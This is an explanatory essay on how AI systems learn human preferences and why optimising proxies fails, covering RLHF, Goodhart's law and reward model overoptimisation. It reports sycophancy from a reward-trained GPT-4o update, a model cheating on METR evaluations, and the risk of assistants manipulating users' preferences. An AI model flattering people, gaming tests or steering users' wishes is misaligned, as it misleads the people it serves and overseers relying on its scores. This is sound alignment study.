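# Learning What Agents Want: Proxy Failure, Circular Questions and AI Help with One's Own Preferences

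## What does it mean for an AI to do what someone wants?

An AI system that works for people has to act on some representation of what they want, such as a numerical score or a guess drawn from a conversation. If the representation is wrong, a system that pursues it competently will do things nobody asked for. Getting it right is part of AI alignment, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the technical project of making AI systems act dependably on the values of one or more people. Economists and philosophers studied what a preference is and how anyone could know it long before AI systems existed.

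### Ana's decision

Ana, an invented example, manages a team at a water company. Her father, who lives alone two hours away, has had a stroke and can no longer manage by himself, and she asks an AI assistant to help her decide whether to leave her job to care for him. She tells the assistant that she wants to keep working. Her past choices suggest otherwise, since she has turned down two promotions that would have taken her further from him and spends most of her leave at his house. If she had a month to think, she might give a third answer, perhaps that she would leave her job if her brother took a share of the nights. She grows tired of listing options and asks the assistant what it thinks she wants.

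Ana's *stated preference* is what she tells the assistant she wants. Her *revealed preference* is what her choices suggest she wants. The term comes from economics, where rational choice theory treats people as choosing what they most prefer, so an observer can infer the preference from the choice. An *idealised preference* is what a person would want after some improvement, such as gaining full information or reflecting for a long time. The answer Ana might give after a month is an example, and nobody, including Ana, has observed it. Her *true preferences* are whatever it is about her that an assistant serving her ought to track, and philosophers dispute both what that is and whether it exists.

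She may also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences or about how others form, read or change them. For example, she may not want software to search her calendar for clues about how she feels. An assistant that did so would go against her wishes, even if it worked out her other preferences perfectly.

*Elicitation* is any procedure for learning a person's preferences, such as asking questions, having her compare options side by side, collecting ratings or recording what she does. The assistant then works with a *proxy*, a stand-in for what Ana wants that can be measured or written down. Engineers mostly write the proxy as a *reward function* (economists say utility function), a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. Ana's might give 5 to part-time work with a hired carer, 4 to leaving and 2 to carrying on as she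 is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to the theorems that support this step. According to the most famous, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's from 1944, some utility function represents a person's ranking of outcomes if that ranking obeys certain axioms of rationality. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or rates them equal. Ana, weighing her father against her work, may do neither, and then no single reward function describes her preferences.

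Finally, *deference* means letting another party's decision stand even when one estimates that a different decision would be better. If Ana decides to leave her job, a deferential assistant helps her write the resignation letter even if it estimates that she will regret leaving.

### From writing goals down to learning them

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really have. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary targets that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it to control the economy. Both were thinking of goals that someone specifies in advance.

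Machine-learning researchers later tried to have the system learn the goal instead. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and colleagues developed in 2017, looks for one that would explain people's judgements of a system's outputs. This is appealing because people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could never write down what makes an answer good.

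### How present systems acquire preferences

Developers begin with a base model, a network trained to predict text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, which are written by either humans or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The next stage of training involves preferences.

In the textbook version, people see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score, to the record of those picks. The fit needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a constant β. For two responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), this works out as

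P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

When β is zero, people choose at random, and when it is large, they pick the higher-scoring response almost every time. With β at 1, people choose A about 73% of the time if it leads by one point and about 95% of the time if it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

If 73 raters in 100 prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one, the gentle reply's fitted score is about one point higher. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters lean slightly towards gentleness or 73 strongly prefer it and the other 27 just as strongly prefer bluntness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this kind of pooling overlooks how contested and plural human values are.

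In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they still assume that a reward function describes what people prefer.

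Current practice is more mixed than the textbook account. In 2025, OpenAI described using several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the crowd workers who help improve its models. Models also do some of the comparing. When Anthropic published a new set of written principles for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses them to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train later versions.

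OpenAI has also checked its principles against people's views in cases where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. In a 2025 study, each participant worked through five to twenty prompts, ranking four responses to each and explaining the rankings. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to reflect different realistic views of how best to answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. The explanations matter because a ranking alone doesn't show why someone put a response first.

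Ana had no part in the training, so the trained scores reflect what raters and models favoured across other people's prompts. Her own wishes reach the assistant only afterwards, through what she types and whatever the product remembers about her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. "The AI has learned human preferences" can therefore mean either that training has given it habits most raters approve of or that it has a good idea of what Ana wants for herself and her father, and the first does not guarantee the second.

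### Writing the goals down again

Developers have meanwhile returned to describing in prose how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents of this kind, and both companies train their models to follow them. The Spec includes defaults, which OpenAI calls the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has specified a preference. A user can shift the tone of answers without asking outright, but only an explicit instruction overrides the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

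Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* asks the model to attend to five things in a request. In Ana's case they might come out as follows.

| What the model should attend to | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires: the outcome wanted from this exchange | Help with thinking the decision through |
| Final goals: the motive behind the request | An arrangement she can live with, and her father too |
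| Background desiderata: standards she might never mention | No messages to her employer |
| Autonomy: her right to decide matters within her own life | Whether to resign is up to her |
| Wellbeing: her long-term flourishing | Her exhaustion counts even if she does not bring it up |

The list has no formula for combining the five, and they could conflict in Ana's case. Respecting her autonomy means helping with her resignation, but concern for her wellbeing might count against resigning. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. That standard is close to *reflective endorsement*, a person's approval of one of their own preferences after considering it and how they came to have it.

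OpenAI revised its Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, ahead of four other values that include human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new example much like Ana's, in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

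The revision also bears on Ana's last question. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The assistant may raise considerations that the user might later regret ignoring, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Idealised preferences can therefore guide what the assistant brings up with Ana, but they do not permit it to act in her place.

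There is even a rule for meta-preferences. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the assistant to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The assistant should check, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. thezvi accepts this as workable but thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly. The disagreement is over whether the user's standing wish or their current one should take priority, and more accurate prediction would not settle it.

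Writing preferences down does not guarantee that a model acts on them. The reasons OpenAI gives for this gap include that training can lag behind the text, that real use produces situations no training covered, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, borrows from systems engineering the distinction between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned. The developer's document is also a proxy, so an assistant could follow every line of it and still serve Ana badly.

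### Four difficulties

*The stand-in fails when pushed too far.* Proxy failure, often called Goodhart's law, occurs when pushing a proxy higher eventually makes things worse by the standard it stands for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had included an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It also noted that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had gone ahead with the release in large part because the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too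 much focus on short-term feedback. Ana, worn out and hoping to hear that she is right, might well have given that model a thumbs-up.

*The target is unclear.* Ana has a stated preference, a revealed one and perhaps an idealised one, and they differ. Calling one of them her real preference requires a theory of what makes a preference worth serving, and such theories differ, especially on which improvements an idealised Ana should undergo. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences shift with time and context. A general-purpose assistant should therefore meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to agree on. The question would then be what a good assistant owes Ana rather than what she prefers, though it is hard to see how anyone could answer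 it without learning a fair amount about her preferences.

*Behaviour alone does not determine what someone wants.* Ana turned down two promotions. Perhaps she wanted to stay near her father, or perhaps she dreaded managing more people and he was a respectable excuse. Her choices fit both explanations, as well as others in which she made a mistake. The choice rule used to fit reward models has the same problem. Doubling β and halving every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so strong preferences followed carelessly look identical to weak ones followed carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more disturbing result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out absurd ones, such as a person acting to frustrate their own preferences. Observers also need assumptions about how people go wrong, which they cannot get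 from behaviour alone.

*Asking can alter it.* When Ana asks the assistant what it thinks she wants, she may have no settled preference for it to report. If it answers that she seems to want to stay near her father, she may take this as a discovery about herself and start to plan around it. If she tells the assistant a week later that it was right, her agreement is poor evidence for the guess, because the guess helped to produce it. This is a *dependency loop*, in which what a person wants depends on the process or party that is trying to find out. It can arise even if the assistant gains nothing by changing what she wants, but training can reward it for doing so. If developers scored the assistant on how often its guesses matched what users went on to do, talking Ana into the guess would raise the score just as well as understanding her would. Such an objective contains an *influence incentive*,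 meaning that changing the person's preferences is part of the best way to score well. Deferring to Ana's final decision would not solve the problem either, since the assistant might already have influenced that decision. Researchers use models known as assistance games to study when an AI that is unsure of someone's preferences has reason to defer to that person. The simplest of these models assume that the preferences are fixed before the AI arrives.

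## Why does optimising a stand-in for what people want go wrong?

Suppose Ana's preferences are settled and nothing the assistant does will change them. An assistant that works from a proxy for those preferences can still serve her badly, and it may serve her worse the harder it optimises the proxy. Optimising a proxy means searching for whatever scores highest on it, either by comparing finished options or by training a system in small steps towards higher scores. A satisfaction rating may predict fairly well which of two ordinary answers Ana would prefer, yet be a terrible way to find the best answer for her among a million.

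### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Noise in the stand-in is enough to cause a *regressional* failure. Say Ana asks an assistant to find a carer for her father, and it picks the one with the best reviews out of several hundred. Reviews depend on luck as well as quality, so the top-reviewed carer has probably been both good and lucky. Ana can still hire that carer, as long as she expects someone a little worse than the reviews suggest.

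An *extremal* failure occurs when the search leaves the range in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Raters who compare ordinary replies may favour the slightly warmer one, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores warmer replies higher. The raters never saw replies so warm that they congratulate Ana on every thought she has, and the reward model may score those higher still. Sometimes this happens because the fitted rule was always too simple, and sometimes because the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for.

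A *causal* failure comes from acting on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that bypasses the goal. People who feel settled about a decision tend to stop asking about it, so a developer might take a drop in follow-up questions as a sign that the assistant has helped. An assistant that made follow-up questions tedious would produce the same drop without settling anything. (It could also raise a proxy by changing what Ana wants, which the assumption of fixed preferences rules out for now.)

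An *adversarial* failure involves another party with its own aims. For example, once care agencies know that assistants choose carers by their reviews, an agency can pay for reviews. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the person using the proxy creates the problem by offering a reward. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

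### Why the winner of a search is overrated

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let each option have a true value V and a proxy score V + E, where E is an error. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average zero, so the proxy has no bias.

Now search 1,000 options and take the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. Proxy scores are more spread out than values, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, which means that on average half of any given score is value:

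E[V | V + E = p] = p / 2

The winner is therefore worth about 2.29. Someone who could see V directly would have found an option worth 3.24.

| Options searched | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A wider search makes the score more misleading, but it also finds better options. The result is disappointing rather than harmful, so it does not count as proxy failure. Garrabrant made the same observation about normally distributed errors, noting that picking the highest score is still the best available strategy.

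Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, because that estimate has probably benefited from an upward error. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. It is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten, because only the very noisy estimates can come out very high. Discounting noisier estimates more heavily can correct for this, but only if the chooser knows how noisy each one is.

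Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. If an AI has a utility function U that people hoped would match their values V, then a search for very high U will tend to find outcomes where U exceeds V. This can happen even if the AI has no ill will. A more capable AI searches more possibilities and so finds smaller flaws in U.

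Yudkowsky argues that having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate, and keep improving it, doesn't remove the problem, because developers can wrongly define what U is an estimate of. Suppose they define the target in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure of the target and takes people's protests as evidence about it. Later it learns all it needs to know about brains, and the definition turns out to favour giving everyone heroin. The AI is no longer uncertain, so it learns nothing new from protests, and people lose the protection its uncertainty gave them. The example shows only that this failure is possible, and Arbital's entry acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

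### Rare, very large errors

One such condition concerns how often the proxy is wildly wrong. In the calculation above, large errors were extremely rare. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 99 options in 100, but each of the others gets a random bonus of 10 to 10,000 points unrelated to its value. A wider search can then do worse. Someone who searches ten options will probably find no bonuses and pick the best of the ten, and over many such searches the chosen option is worth about 1.4 on average. Someone who searches 1,000 options will find about ten bonuses and pick the option with the largest, which is worth about 0 on average, the same as an option picked at random.

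Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. (The bonuses above are not strictly heavy-tailed, because they have a ceiling, but they have the same effect over this range.) The result describes how the average value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of value and has a much heavier tail than value does, this average falls back towards the average for all options. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

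The result matters for language models because of how developers try to contain the errors of reward models. During reinforcement learning they usually penalise the model for straying from the version they started with. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x and P(x) is the trained model's, the divergence is

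KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails when rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose a model shifts just enough probability that five responses in a million score above one million. That adds at least 5 to its average reward. If the original model's chance of exceeding a score x was 1/x², a heavy tail, it gave such responses about once in a trillion, and the shift adds less than 0.0001 to the KL divergence. If the chance was e^(−x), such responses were far rarer, so the same shift adds about 5. With a heavy tail, a model can therefore get a huge average reward while behaving almost exactly like the original and being no more useful.

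Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and found that the scores from one reward model, Starling 7B, followed roughly a normal distribution. Scores for strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for texts that Starling would overrate. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 and KL divergence by more than 13, a small gain for a large divergence. They could not search every possible text, but the evidence points to light tails in both models.

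Other experiments with reward models, however, show quality falling as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value are not independent. Whatever earns a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. Flattery may be an example, since it can raise the rating of advice while making the advice worse. They also describe a case in which the proxy is right on average at every level of value and still fails. Its errors can be large for mediocre options but are zero for very good and very bad ones. Only a mediocre option can then reach an extremely high score, so optimising hard enough always selects one.

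### What the proxy leaves out

So far the proxy has been a distorted measure of everything Ana values, but many proxies accurately measure only part of what a person values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Limited resources stop all the attributes from rising together, and each attribute has a minimum. The proxy counts only J of the attributes, where J < L.

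They first prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it a little without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

The main illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, so true value is 16. As the system gives up diversity and wellbeing for more revenue and engagement, true value rises to its maximum of 20, with all four at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still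 rise, so the system continues. If the attributes cannot fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and wellbeing at zero. The proxy and true value are then both about 14.1, which leaves true value lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask when optimising an incomplete proxy is bound to do harm. Their condition sets aside any lower limits on the attributes. It requires that, for every level of value, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising every incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

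The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls the condition Compactness and argues that it does not capture what goes wrong. His example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, true value is x + y, and resources limit the possible states to those where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0, where 2^x can be at most 19, so x is about 4.25. The value of that state is also about 4.25.

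Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Optimising the proxy lowers value from 6 to 4.25 if we start at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if we start at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, since it does not take into account the starting point or that y cannot fall below zero. In Neth's terms, compactness is too weak a condition, because a situation can satisfy it and still improve under the proxy. The theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and y cannot do so in this example.

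Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. For example, 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y))) ranks all the states exactly as x + y does, but its values all lie between 0 and 1, so Compactness fails. Optimising the proxy still has the same effect on the world. It would be strange if rescaling the numbers removed the danger of a proxy, and Neth adds that there are independent reasons to think utility should be bounded.

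Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state where true value is highest, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to such a state, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. But missing the best state is a minor problem if things have still improved.

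*Actual Balance* holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), where value is 6, because the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2), where value is only 4. So the danger is greatest for people who already have a reasonable mixture of the things they care about. If Ana has work she likes and time with her father, an assistant that maximises her income could easily make her life worse.

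Neth also measures the loss as the gap between the best possible value and the value the proxy reaches, which is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding out what someone really values and pursuing that is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.4 in value. This gives developers a reason to use proxies when the loss is small and better information is hard to get.

These theorems concern the long run and don't establish how soon the trouble starts. In Neth's example, an optimiser starting at (3, 3) might first use up spare resources, raising x to about 3.58 and value to 6.58, before it begins to sacrifice y. Another might sacrifice y immediately.

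A proxy can go wrong even when it includes everything that matters to a person. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that count every attribute but weigh them differently from the person. In one of their examples, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it puts enough weight on the number of meals, it will serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In general, optimising such a proxy never wastes resources, but it can lead to any of the possible compromises, including the one the person likes least. How bad that is depends on the range of compromises available.

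Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that almost always agrees with human values. However small the permitted disagreement, they can construct a proxy whose highest score falls on the worst possible state, by adding a thin spike to the score there. This proves that good average agreement does not guarantee a good outcome under unlimited optimisation. It does not show that training tends to produce such spikes, and they acknowledge that the construction is not very natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training is likely to produce.

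### When a proxy is harmless

An incomplete proxy can be safe. Suppose Ana asks for the cheapest train to her father's town, and three trains all arrive before lunch. Price omits nearly everything she cares about, but the choice of train barely affects those other things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the proxy weights the remaining ones as the person does, any gain on the proxy is a real gain.

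A proxy is also harmless if its highest score falls on the best state. Neth gives an example in which value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Setting x to 0 and y to 5 maximises both value and the proxy, so ignoring x does no harm. Light-tailed errors that are independent of value also do little damage, since a wider search keeps finding better options. A proxy can also help when the starting point is poor or the search is short. It is hard to know in advance which of these situations applies, so researchers have studied what happens when they optimise real reward models.

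### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every response at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against these smaller models using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.

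The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues called this *overoptimisation*. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that vary smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. A little calculus shows that R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero when d is e, or about 2.7, times larger. In terms of KL divergence, a model that goes about 7.4 times as far as it should has lost all the improvement. Larger language models performed better overall but overoptimised by about the same amount.

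Direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train no separate reward model, also overoptimise, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The same formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Models trained this way often pick up simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

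Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias extended this work in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained proxies from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and held across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

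So the effect is regular enough to predict in the laboratory. But all three studies use a model as the gold standard, and a small model imitating a larger one may not make the same mistakes as a model imitating people. The curves are good evidence that quality can peak and then decline, but weaker evidence of where it would peak for human users.

Optimising an imperfect proxy sometimes lowers the true reward, but not always. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) compared proxies with the known true reward in simulated environments. True reward fell under continued optimisation in about a fifth of the experiments. That is common enough to worry about, but the figure depends on the environments and proxies tested, so it is weak evidence of how often a deployed assistant would fail.

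### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose training rewarded thumbs-up ratings, is a well-documented case of this problem in a deployed product. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply at that moment, not whether the advice turns out well, which the user may not learn for months. Flattery raises the rating and can make the advice worse, so the rating's error is not independent of the advice's value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is true of reward models generally.

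OpenAI's account also shows that proxies can agree and still be wrong. The company's automated tests and user trial both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. In hindsight, the testers' unease was better evidence than the measurements. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

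More capable models still game the measures used to evaluate them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tries to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may understate what it could have done without cheating. The test score is a proxy for ability, and cheating makes it less reliable.

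### Remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained by spending a little more of the available resources on it. In Neth's example, at the point (4, 2), resources spent on y produce four times as much value as resources spent on x, so a proxy that counts only x is no longer the right one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds the others fixed, repeated revision leads to the best possible state. The result assumes Compactness, and Neth points out that it also requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters. People who could measure all of this would have little need for a proxy. Replacing a proxy when people notice it failing is more realistic but comes with no such guarantee.

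In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, David Manheim expects adjustable metrics and limits on optimisation to help with regressional and extremal failures. He worries more about causal failures, because the people overseeing an AI may share its mistakes about how the world works. If nobody realises that birds eat crop pests, a plan to protect crops by killing birds will look safe to everyone who checks it.

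*Stopping early.* Neth considers a modest strategy: optimise the best proxy available, stop if things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge, since people need only tell whether value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard when effects take time to appear or a change could have other causes. If Ana feels worse after following the assistant's advice, the cause may be her father's health. The strategy also assumes that an AI will let people stop it.

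Karwowski and colleagues developed a stopping rule that prevented the decline in every one of their experiments. But the rule is deliberately pessimistic and often stops optimisation too soon. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the available reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI in advance. Developers have no mathematical description of the gap between what they intended and what the system learned, so they cannot tell a harmless gap from one that will become disastrous under more optimisation. Maier and colleagues conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their argument is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish where the limit should be. They also suggest that severe failure is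 plausibly the default. This is harder to support because it depends on errors in real systems that researchers have barely begun to measure, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not show the heavy tails that would make failure most likely.

Developers can require a system to do well on several proxies at once, so that exploiting a flaw in one is not enough. This helps when the proxies have different flaws, but Neth notes that it fails when they all omit the same thing. An added proxy can also do damage, as OpenAI believes the thumbs-up signal did in GPT-4o.

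*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for reducing the risk from a flawed objective by limiting how hard a system optimises it. One is Jessica Taylor's *quantilisers* (2016), which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs because these don't rely on training to produce the right values.

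The example of random bonuses shows how this could help. Among 1,000 options, about ten have a large bonus added to their score that is unrelated to their value. Picking the highest score leads to one of these, worth about 0 on average. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% chooses among 100 options, about 90 of which have accurate scores, so the expected value of its choice is about 1.6. No option is more than ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from all 1,000, so bad options that were rare stay fairly rare.

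That protection lowers the expected value when the proxy's errors are less extreme. With the normally distributed errors of the first calculation, the same quantiliser has an expected value of about 1.24, compared with 2.29 for choosing the highest score. The protection also weakens if the fraction is too small. If the quantiliser in the bonus example picked from the top 1%, most of its ten candidates would carry a bonus, and the expected value would fall below 0.5. To set the fraction well, a developer needs to know roughly how common the worst errors are, and can't learn this from the proxy's scores alone.

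## What would count as a person's true preferences?

A proxy for Ana's preferences can be wrong only if something determines what her true preferences are. In a mathematical model, the modeller can stipulate this. Neth set true value equal to x + y, and Gao and colleagues treated a larger reward model's scores as the true value. But nobody can stipulate what Ana wants. Philosophers and economists have proposed several answers, from what she wants at this moment to what she would want after a long hypothetical education. Assistants built on different answers might treat her quite differently.

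Most of this work is about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it, which is not quite the same as what she wants. Ana might leave her job to care for her father while knowing that her own life will be harder for it. David Sobel's *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998) criticises a model that counts every preference towards a person's well-being, even those that come from loyalty or morality, because it rules out clear-headed self-sacrifice. An assistant that served only Ana's well-being might have to talk her out of caring for her father. So a theory can be right about her well-being and still be a poor guide to what an assistant should do for her.

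### Present desires and choices

The simplest candidate for Ana's true preferences is whatever she wants now. She wants to keep working, so the assistant should help her do that. Her current wants at least exist and are hers. But people often want things, or fail to want them, because they are mistaken or uninformed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He adds that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet would love it. Ana may want to keep her job as it is only because she hasn't heard that her employer lets carers work three days a week.

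What a person wants can also depend on what she chooses. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers a person who would prefer whichever life she did not choose. Ana might miss the office if she leaves and regret the lost time with her father if she stays. Bykvist concludes that only how she feels about a life while leading it matters to how good that life is for her. An assistant could then ask how Ana would feel about each life while leading it, but the answer depends on her future attitudes and leaves out what she wants today.

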